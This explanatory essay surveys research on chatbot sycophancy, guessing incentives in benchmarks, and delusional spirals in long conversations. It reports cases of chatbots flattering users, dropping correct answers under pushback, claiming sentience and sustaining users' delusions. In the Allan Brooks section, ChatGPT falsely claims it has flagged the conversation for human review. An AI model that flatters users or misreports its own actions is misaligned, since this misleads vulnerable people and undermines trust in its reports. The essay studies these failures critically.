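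This explanation works well for a chatbot that makes up an obscure fact, but poorly for the shop assistant in the *Machine Bullshit* experiment. That assistant had the product list in its input and mostly reported listed features correctly until the researchers trained it on customers' satisfaction. The proof also covers only models that have just finished pretraining. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so something else must explain why chatbots still guess.

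### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose a chatbot can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses all 40, on average it will get 10 right and 30 wrong.

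| Scoring | Abstains on 40 questions | Guesses on 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 1, wrong 0, "I don't know" 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Correct 1, wrong −1, "I don't know" 0 | 60 | 40 |

Under the usual scoring, the guesser looks like the better model. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

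p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a mistake costs nine points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

The arithmetic is sound, and a company that selects models by benchmark scores will tend to select models that guess, whatever its users think. But the paper doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from benchmarks. Measuring this would require training the same model under both kinds of scoring. Annotators' preference for confident answers also encourages guessing, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues. Better benchmarks wouldn't remove that incentive. Benchmarks are also unlikely to cause flattery, since tests such as maths tests don't reward agreeing with the user.

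### Sycophancy without engagement data

Training on paid annotators' ratings alone can make a model sycophantic. The crowdworkers who rated replies for the HH-RLHF dataset preferred replies that agreed with the user somewhat more than half the time, and their ratings were not based on how long anyone used a product.

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even without human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. During preference training, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user objected rose from 12% to 32%. Much of the training data consisted of pairs in which a large model had written the "better" reply and a small model the "worse" one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The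 rate reached 35% after training on these pairs alone, but fell to 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the small model's replies counted as better.

Almost nothing in the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred replies agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. OLMo 3 apparently picked up sycophancy along with the large model's general style. This shows how one model can pass sycophancy to another, but not how the large model became sycophantic.

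*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that preference training isn't the main cause. It reports three sycophancy tests on three open models, including OLMo, after each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, other models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human approval may have shaped the examples before the three tested models learned from them.

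The measured effect also depends heavily on the choice of test. Blank and colleagues saw the rate more than double in OLMo 3, but Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised a similar measure in the same model only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

Researchers may disagree partly because they use "sycophancy" for two behaviours. One is shifting towards an answer suggested in the question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models that have only been pretrained already do this. They shift further if the suggestion comes from a professor than if it comes from a stranger who is usually wrong, which is partly sensible, because an expert's opinion is evidence. The other behaviour is abandoning a correct answer when the user says only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and it mostly appeared in later training.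 The released models did this more than half the time on the questions they were least sure of.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) used moral questions to trace both behaviours through 741 saved stages of 30 models. In most of the models, both were present before fine-tuning began, and later training could strengthen or weaken them. OLMo 3, for instance, gave in to opposing opinions much more often when its developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining. This conflicts with what Yao's team found about bare objections, possibly because Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer for it, and a model may be more likely to abandon an answer it didn't choose.

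All of these models are open, and most are small, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But they show that sycophancy in a product is not, on its own, evidence that the company optimised for engagement.

### Flattery as a way to avoid checks

A company could also have a reason to make its chatbot sycophantic even if no user or rater rewarded agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, prove this with a mathematical model of a company and a user. The company advertises how reliable its chatbot is, for instance at mathematics. The user asks about another subject, on which the chatbot is less reliable, and she doesn't know whether it is as reliable as advertised. She already expects a certain answer, and the chatbot has this information. The company chooses in advance a rule for turning the chatbot's best estimate into a reply,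 and the user knows the rule. She checks some replies and learns the true answer when she does. The company wants her to remain as confident as possible that the chatbot is as reliable as advertised.

If the user checks all answers equally often, the company makes the chatbot disagree with her more than its evidence warrants. A reliable source has good evidence of its own, so its estimates often differ a lot from what she expected. A chatbot with weak evidence should stay closer to her expectations, so it has to exaggerate the difference to look reliable.

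Flattery becomes worthwhile for the company if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. Checks hurt a company with a less reliable chatbot, because the chatbot's answers tend to be further from the truth. The company therefore prefers answers close to what the user already believes, which she checks less often.

Suppose she expects to lose 5 kg on a diet and the chatbot's best estimate is 7 kg, a typical gap. The table uses reliability figures from an example in the paper, in which a source as good as advertised would give its own evidence 97% of the weight, but this chatbot should give its evidence only 30%.

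| How the user checks | The company's best reply |
|---|---|
| Never | 8.6 kg |
| A quarter of answers, whatever they are | 7.4 kg |
| Every answer | 7.1 kg |
| Rarely if unsurprising, up to a quarter if surprising | Between 5 and 7 kg |

With the last pattern of checking, the chatbot shifts about 85% of its answers towards the user's view and exaggerates the most surprising ones. Cheng and Reshidi also prove that reporting every estimate truthfully is never the company's best policy, however the user checks.

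The proof shows what would suit a company with this goal, but it includes no data on how companies train chatbots or how people check them. It is also only partly an alternative to the engagement explanation, because Cheng and Reshidi justify the company's goal by assuming that a user leaves once she is convinced that the chatbot is unreliable. The company in their model gets no reward for agreeing with users, but it still has a commercial motive to keep them. The chatbot's replies also still depend on the evidence, because the proof assumes that a higher estimate always produces a higher reply. The proof can therefore explain why a chatbot shades its answers, but not why it would give the same answer whatever the facts were.

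### Agents and repeated requests

People increasingly use chatbots as agents, which work through a task in many steps and often receive feedback along the way. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, argues that this feedback makes sycophancy worse. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. The models judged the reviews in a single answer, after being asked "Are you sure?", after the user disagreed, and after listing reasons for and against. Average accuracy fell from 60.4% for single answers to 54.2% after the user disagreed. "Are you sure?" alone changed 4% to 11% of the answers.

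This is weak evidence about agents. The models are no longer current, the objections followed a script, and the models had no tools. A real agent can open a file or run a program, which may help it check the facts. The main measure of sycophancy was the share of reviews that a model called genuine, but the scripted user contradicted every answer, so a higher share doesn't mean that the model agreed with the user more.

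The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its headline result is a rise of 12.8 points in that share, but the rises for the six models average 11.2. It also reports that disagreement turned 19.4% of answers from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy by about 13 points, not the reported 6.

The experiment by Yao and colleagues is better evidence that a second message matters. When a wrong suggestion came with the question, models that had gone through later training followed it for 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same words came as a reply to their answer, they followed it 61% to 100% of the time.

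### Do users leave unreliable chatbots?

Some people doubt that engagement and accuracy conflict in the long run. A chatbot that gives wrong answers wastes its users' time and money, and they can switch to a competitor. A company that wants people to stay for years would have to make its chatbot accurate.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides some support for this. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers then sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

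However, the ordinary chatbot in the experiment already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of validation users like best. If so, competition would stop sycophancy from growing but wouldn't remove it.

An experiment that reduced sycophancy points the same way. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions. When told to put accuracy before agreement, the model scored 81.9% on factual questions while a user argued for wrong answers, compared with 59.6% without special instructions. Yet people who talked to this more accurate version rated it less satisfying, less respectful and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The versions told to be sycophantic got no better ratings than the ordinary one.

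People don't always reject extra sycophancy, though. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

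People made all these choices after short conversations, so they had little time to discover that an answer was wrong. The claim that unreliable products lose users is more plausible for work such as programming, where mistakes soon become obvious, than for personal advice.

A chatbot company's incentives may depend on how it earns money. Advertisers pay for attention, so longer conversations can bring in more revenue. A company that charges a fixed monthly fee has less reason to prolong conversations, because they raise its computing costs. It still wants customers to renew, though, and a flattered customer may renew as readily as a well-informed one. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users already see sycophancy as a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. Their suspicion is understandable, but it isn't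 evidence of what companies do. The survey of 102 models tested for a trend over time, not for whether chatbots funded by advertising are more sycophantic than those funded by subscriptions. A fairer test would compare versions of one company's chatbot with and without advertising, provided the company tunes them separately.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Researchers could fine-tune one base model and then train three copies of it, rewarding one for predicted engagement, one for paid annotators' preferences, and one for answers that someone had checked for accuracy. The three would need the same questions and the same amount of training. A fourth copy, with no further training, would show how much of the problem existed before this training. The researchers could then change the documents given to each copy and see whether its answers changed.

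| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| All four copies ignore the evidence equally often | Pretraining or fine-tuning |
| The engagement and annotator copies are equally bad, and worse than the untrained copy | Rewarding approval of any kind |
| Only the engagement copy is worse than the untrained copy | Rewarding engagement in particular |

They could also test the effect of benchmarks by training the accuracy copy twice, once with credit for answering "I don't know" and once without.

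None of the studies described so far made this comparison. Huang and Cai came closest by comparing models that different developers had trained from the same base. One of their questions concerned someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the probability that it changed the verdict rose from 12% to 94% in one model, but only from 49% to 60% in another with the same base. Later training therefore affects which questions a model gives in on. But the developers had used different data and methods, and none of the models was trained for engagement.

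Even the copy trained on checked accuracy might be sycophantic. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, preference training made OLMo 3 agree with users' opinions on subjects such as politics 2.2 points more often. The next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, added another 11.7 points.

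## How do long conversations build consistent but unfounded stories?

A chatbot can start giving unfounded answers during a single conversation, whatever behaviour its developers rewarded in training. Before each reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. An unsupported claim therefore becomes part of the input to later replies, and after a few hundred messages much of the conversation may depend on it.

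### How a guess becomes a premise

Suppose that at turn 5 of a conversation, a man researching his family asks a chatbot whether his great-grandfather Thomas, a carpenter in Belfast, could have worked on the Titanic. The chatbot has no record of Thomas, but it replies that he very probably did, because the shipyard employed many carpenters. At turn 12 the man asks what Thomas would have built, and the chatbot suggests the grand staircase. At turn 30 it attributes a scar in a family photograph to a shipyard accident. At turn 50 the man asks for a short biography, and the chatbot writes that Thomas built the Titanic's grand staircase.

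The model writes likely continuations, and most texts don't contradict themselves halfway through. Each reply therefore fits the ones before it, even though nobody has looked at the shipyard's employment records. By turn 50, the input still includes the original "very probably", but it also includes thousands of words in which Thomas worked on the Titanic, so a biography that mentions the ship is a likely continuation.

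Correcting the error also becomes more awkward as the conversation goes on. At turn 6 the chatbot would have had to withdraw one sentence, but by turn 50 it would have to withdraw its claims about the staircase and the accident, along with the biography, and disappoint a man who may already have told his relatives. Training for approval could make this worse. Meta's engagement training, for example, scored one reply at a time, so a reply that built smoothly on an old mistake could still score well.

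Meanwhile the story becomes more coherent. A carpenter with a scar from a shipyard accident is more likely to have worked on the ship, so the two claims support each other by Lewis's test. But the accident was a guess based on the first guess, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Memory and user profiles

Starting a new conversation should remove the error, unless the chatbot has a memory feature like ChatGPT's. If the software saves the claim that the man's great-grandfather built the staircase, the next conversation starts with the same error.

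Personal details can also make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without context from these conversations, and checked whether the replies told the user they had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile of the student increased agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly. Personalisation does not explain the whole effect, because Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversation was synthetic and unrelated to the user.

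Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 with 14 models and invented users. They measured how often a model endorsed a claim it should have questioned. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

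They also tested the effect of a long conversation. About 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.5 points. A conversation containing personal material raised it by about 2 points, even when the material came from a different invented user. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to make models more agreeable. However, these conversations were written in advance, so the models were not building on their own mistakes. Neither study tested whether a false claim saved from one conversation returns as a premise in the next.

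### The chat logs of 19 users

A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief turn by turn. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public appeal, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

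The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message.

| What the message contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates or summarises what the user wrote | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
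| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

These figures are probably too high, because people who checked a sample of the messages Gemini had flagged confirmed only about two thirds of them. Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (more than 80%, according to their introduction), but this total includes replies that merely summarised what the user had written, and such summaries can be accurate.

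The team manually checked every message flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%.

Moore and colleagues also used a regression to find out which messages came before long conversations. In simplified form, it is

log(messages remaining) = a + b · code + c · position

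where code is 1 if the message has a given code and 0 if it doesn't, and position is how far through the conversation it comes. A message with the code is followed by e^b times as many further messages as one without it, so a b of 0.7 means about twice as many. For messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the remaining conversation was more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot claimed sentience also came before longer conversations.

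This is a correlation. A chatbot's declaration of love might keep someone talking, but a person already attached to a chatbot will probably both write more romantic messages and stay longer. Conversations also have different purposes. A request for a recipe, for example, usually ends quickly and rarely involves romance. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

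The selection of participants also limits the study. The logs came from people who had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of equally heavy users who had come to no harm, and chatbots may flatter those users just as often.

### The chatbot's influence on itself

In a companion study of the same 19 people, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to work out what keeps a delusion going. They used software to label each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and then estimated how far earlier messages predicted later ones. For a chatbot message, their model has the form

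log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here p is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and α sets the baseline. The user's earlier delusional messages have influence z₁, and the chatbot's have influence z₂. Each new delusional message adds to the relevant z, which is then multiplied by e^(−λ) every turn. The weights β determine how much each influence affects p. A matching equation covers the user's messages.

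| Influence | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest by far, with an increase of 1.09 in the log-odds that a message endorses a delusion, which roughly triples the odds. This influence is large partly because the effects of successive messages add up. The chatbot's own messages have a decay rate (λ) of 0.27 and lose about a quarter of their influence each turn, so the combined influence of a steady run of them reaches 1 / (1 − e^(−0.27)), or 4.2 times that of one message. The user's messages have a λ of 1.51 and lose over three quarters of their influence on the chatbot each turn, so a steady run reaches only 1.3 times the influence of one message.

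Users thus tended to cause sudden jumps in delusional content, and the chatbot then sustained that content. This would be expected if a chatbot treats its earlier claims as premises. It suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot can sustain a false story by staying consistent with its own earlier claims. It doesn't need engagement training to do this, since ordinary text prediction already favours consistency.

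The evidence is indirect, however. Earlier messages can predict later ones without causing them. If a user sets up a mystical role-play, that set-up may lead the chatbot to make mystical claims for the next hundred turns, whatever it wrote in the previous turn. The labelling may also have exaggerated the links between neighbouring messages, because the software was given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one. Mehta and colleagues ruled out as unethical an experiment that would induce delusions in people. But researchers could take a harmless conversation like the one about Thomas, remove the first false claim and its consequences from the input, and ask the model the final question again.

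### Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT

In May 2025, soon after OpenAI withdrew an April update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, a user named Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a delusional spiral. He later let Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyse the transcripts, which contain over a million words.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet's security and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT urged him to report them to the National Security Agency and other government bodies. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

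These ideas fit together. A person who finds a flaw that threatens the internet should warn the authorities, and might need a shield if the world depends on them. A reader who accepted the first claim would find the others less strange. The story about Thomas grew in the same way.

When Brooks finally realised that the story was false, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks doubted this and asked whether it was true. ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert and that it had triggered another manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

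ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Its status report was therefore not based on evidence, and would presumably have been the same whether or not anyone at OpenAI was reading. Brooks no longer believed the original story, so agreement with his delusion can't explain these replies. But ChatGPT was still telling him what he wanted to hear, and its later messages were consistent with its first promise of a review.

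Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and how to change what it remembered about him. After he complained, the team sent a general message about hallucination and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. Adler says OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He recommends, among other things, giving chatbots an accurate list of their features.

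The case shows that ChatGPT could maintain an elaborate false story for weeks and mislead a user who directly questioned it. It can't show how often that happens or whether training on user signals caused this behaviour.

### Psychiatric explanations

In psychiatry, *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot adapts to it and supports it. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and returns with a firmer version of the suspicion, which becomes part of the chatbot's input. Mehta and colleagues found some support for such a loop, because their statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user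 as well as the user's influence on the chatbot.

Dohnány and colleagues also simulated the process in 300 ten-turn conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The simulated user began by wondering whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of a team lunch. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is weak evidence about people, since no person took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

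They expect people with existing mental health conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolated or socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot to company, and then have fewer friends to question a strange idea. But users don't have to be ill to be at risk. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a formal model to argue that even a perfectly rational user could be drawn into delusion.

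Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that three features of chatbots combine in an "amplification spiral". A chatbot mirrors the user's language, produces material tailored to the user's life and ideas, and validates beliefs without testing them against reality. Unlike a friend, it also never gets tired or irritated during a conversation that lasts for hours.

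In one of their examples, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. ChatGPT praised his eye and, according to press reports, found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. The receipt was real evidence, and the chatbot had it in the input, but the interpretation came from the story the man and the chatbot had already built.

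Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis. Other researchers have found that chatbots copy their users' style, but nobody has yet shown that more copying leads to more delusions. The features are also hard to separate in real conversations, because a personalised reply in the user's own words will often flatter them too.

### Were the users already ill?

Sceptics point out that people had delusions about technology long before chatbots. In 1919, a psychoanalyst described patients' beliefs about an "influencing machine", and radio, television and satellites have all featured in delusions since. Perhaps people who would have become ill anyway now have delusions about chatbots. Reported cases are also a biased sample. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) observes that dramatic stories are more likely to reach journalists and medical journals, while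 hardly anything is known about the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm.

The neuroscientist Michael Halassa suggests in *AI Psychosis?* that press stories about dangerous chatbots affect how people experience their conversations and how they explain their distress afterwards. Clegg points out in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* that the popular term "AI psychosis" implies a cause and a diagnosis that doctors have not established. Most reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, such as hearing voices or disorganised thinking.

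Individual medical cases rarely show whether a chatbot caused a patient's illness. The title of *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* identifies another cause, substance use. Augustin and colleagues summarise a case in which a patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication and returning to the chatbot, so either change could have been responsible.

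For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at a Tennessee medical centre, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. In 18 cases the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in only three did it seem to have triggered symptoms in someone who had been well.

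This supports the sceptics up to a point. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Yet 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of psychotic patients who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. These findings are compatible because someone can take medication for depression for years before becoming psychotic. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask a new patient more questions about what preceded the episode.

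Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can start the downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. A user's earlier illness would not excuse the chatbot's answers, which were unfounded whoever received them.

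### How common are these spirals?

Nobody knows how often this happens. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, but it collects reports from people who come forward, so we can't infer much about frequency from its count.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate comes from the company's own automated analysis, and outsiders have not validated it. More importantly, it does not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some people in any group of 800 million would be psychotic or manic in a given week even without a chatbot.

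The 28 patients in Tennessee amount to 0.013% of the mental health patients whose records the researchers searched. This figure is hardly comparable with OpenAI's estimate, although Bergson and colleagues regard the two as consistent. The hospital figure is a share of patients over more than three years and requires a diagnosis and a doctor's note about AI, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week. The hospital figure is probably too low even for its own patients, because doctors can only record chatbot use that they have heard about. It also misses anyone who, like the man with the carpenter in his family, left a long conversation with a false belief but no symptoms.

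## Why can careful users be misled, and why do they come back?

People can reason carefully from what a chatbot tells them and still become sure of something false. This can happen even when all the chatbot's examples are true, if its choice of examples depends on what the user already thinks and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world. Users also tend to like chatbots that agree with them, so they have little reason to look elsewhere.

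### Examples drawn from the user's own theory

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. They point out that a chatbot will probably agree both with a user who asks whether films are getting longer and with one who asks whether they are getting shorter.

Suppose a user thinks films are equally likely to be getting longer or shorter, but mentions that they seem to be getting longer. The chatbot replies with three recent films that run for nearly three hours. All three exist, but they are examples that fit her suggestion rather than a random selection of recent releases. Say each is three times as likely to turn up if films are getting longer as if they are getting shorter. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each film triples her odds that films are getting longer, from 1:1 to 3:1,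 then 9:1, then 27:1, which is a probability of 27/28, or about 96%.

Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot would have given anyone the same films. Another undecided user who happened to mention that films seem to be getting shorter would get three short films and end up 96% sure of the opposite. Their beliefs would still average 50%, so together they would have learned nothing about films.

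Batista and Griffiths prove this more generally. Let p(h) be the probability that users give to a hypothesis h before the chatbot replies. The proof assumes that users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so if they think h is 60% likely, 60% of them state it. The chatbot then draws an example d from the stated hypothesis h\*. Across all users, the chance of seeing d is

p(d) = Σ p(d | h\*) · p(h\*), summed over the hypotheses h\*

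A user who sees d updates her belief in h by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) · p(h) / p(d)

The p(d) in this formula is how likely the user thought d was, and it is the same sum as before. To get the average belief after the reply, we multiply each updated belief by the chance of seeing that example and add up the results:

Σ p(d) · p(d | h) · p(h) / p(d) = p(h) · Σ p(d | h) = p(h), summed over the examples d

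The average does not change, because the chatbot supplies each example as often as users expected to see it and the two p(d) terms cancel. An unbiased chatbot would supply examples as often as they occur in the world, so the terms would not cancel and the average would move towards the truth.

Suppose users are 60% sure that films are getting longer. An example has a 75% chance of being a long film if they are right and a 25% chance if they are wrong. The table gives their average belief after one example.

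| Source of the example | Films really are getting longer | Films really are getting shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A random recent film | 70% | 45% |
| The theory the user stated | 60% | 60% |

The bottom row is the same in both columns, so these examples have no contact with evidence.

Each user still becomes more certain. If a user keeps to one theory, the chatbot keeps drawing examples from it, and most of them fit that theory better than its rivals. Her confidence therefore approaches 100%, whether or not the theory is true. The average across users does not change because others become just as sure of other theories.

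The result depends on the assumption about which theory users state. If they always stated the one they thought more likely, everyone in this example would say that films are getting longer, and one reply would raise the average to 70% even if films were getting shorter.

### A hidden rule about numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the hidden rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated the chance that their guess was right from 0 to 100. The chatbot, GPT-5.1, supplied new numbers between rounds.

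The examples the chatbot supplied depended on the group. If a participant thought the numbers went up by two, a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12. A disconfirming one might offer 2-8-14, which doesn't fit that theory but does fit the real rule. A third group got random even numbers from a prepared list. The default chatbot had no instructions about how to choose its examples.

| Examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
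|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those using the default chatbot. They also lost a lot of confidence, which was appropriate, since most of them had not found the rule. Users of the default chatbot became slightly more confident, even though only about one in 17 was right.

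The experiment gives weaker evidence that confirming examples prevent discovery. The 5.7-percentage-point gap between the confirming and disconfirming groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Random examples may have helped for a reason other than the lack of confirmation. The numbers 2-8-14, for example, still go up in equal steps, so they may lead people to another theory that is too narrow. The effect on confidence was much clearer, with confidence rising in the confirming group and falling in the disconfirming one.

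More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. But even if all the dropouts had failed to find the rule, the random group's success rate would have been about 25%.

Praise alone doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to validate people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

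It is unclear why the default chatbot behaved so much like the confirming one. Batista and Griffiths suggest training on people's ratings as one possible cause. The model may also have treated a stated theory as a request to verify it, or continued the conversation in the way most consistent with what the user had written. The puzzle took about five minutes and little depended on it, so people might behave differently with a belief they care about.

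### Simulated spirals

A real chatbot is sycophantic only some of the time. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by researchers at MIT and the University of Washington, simulates conversations with such a chatbot. In the paper's running example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

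1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current beliefs.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to safety. If vaccines were dangerous, the chance would be 40%.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if that means inventing it. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
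4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and reports truthfully.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous after hearing 12 more reports of danger than of safety. The researchers call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

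With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), only a run of bad luck can cause a spiral, and the chance of that is under 1%. Spirals were already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and they became more frequent as π rose, occurring in half of all conversations at π = 1. At that level, the evidence has no influence, and the user becomes convinced of one view or the other depending on which opinion she stated first.

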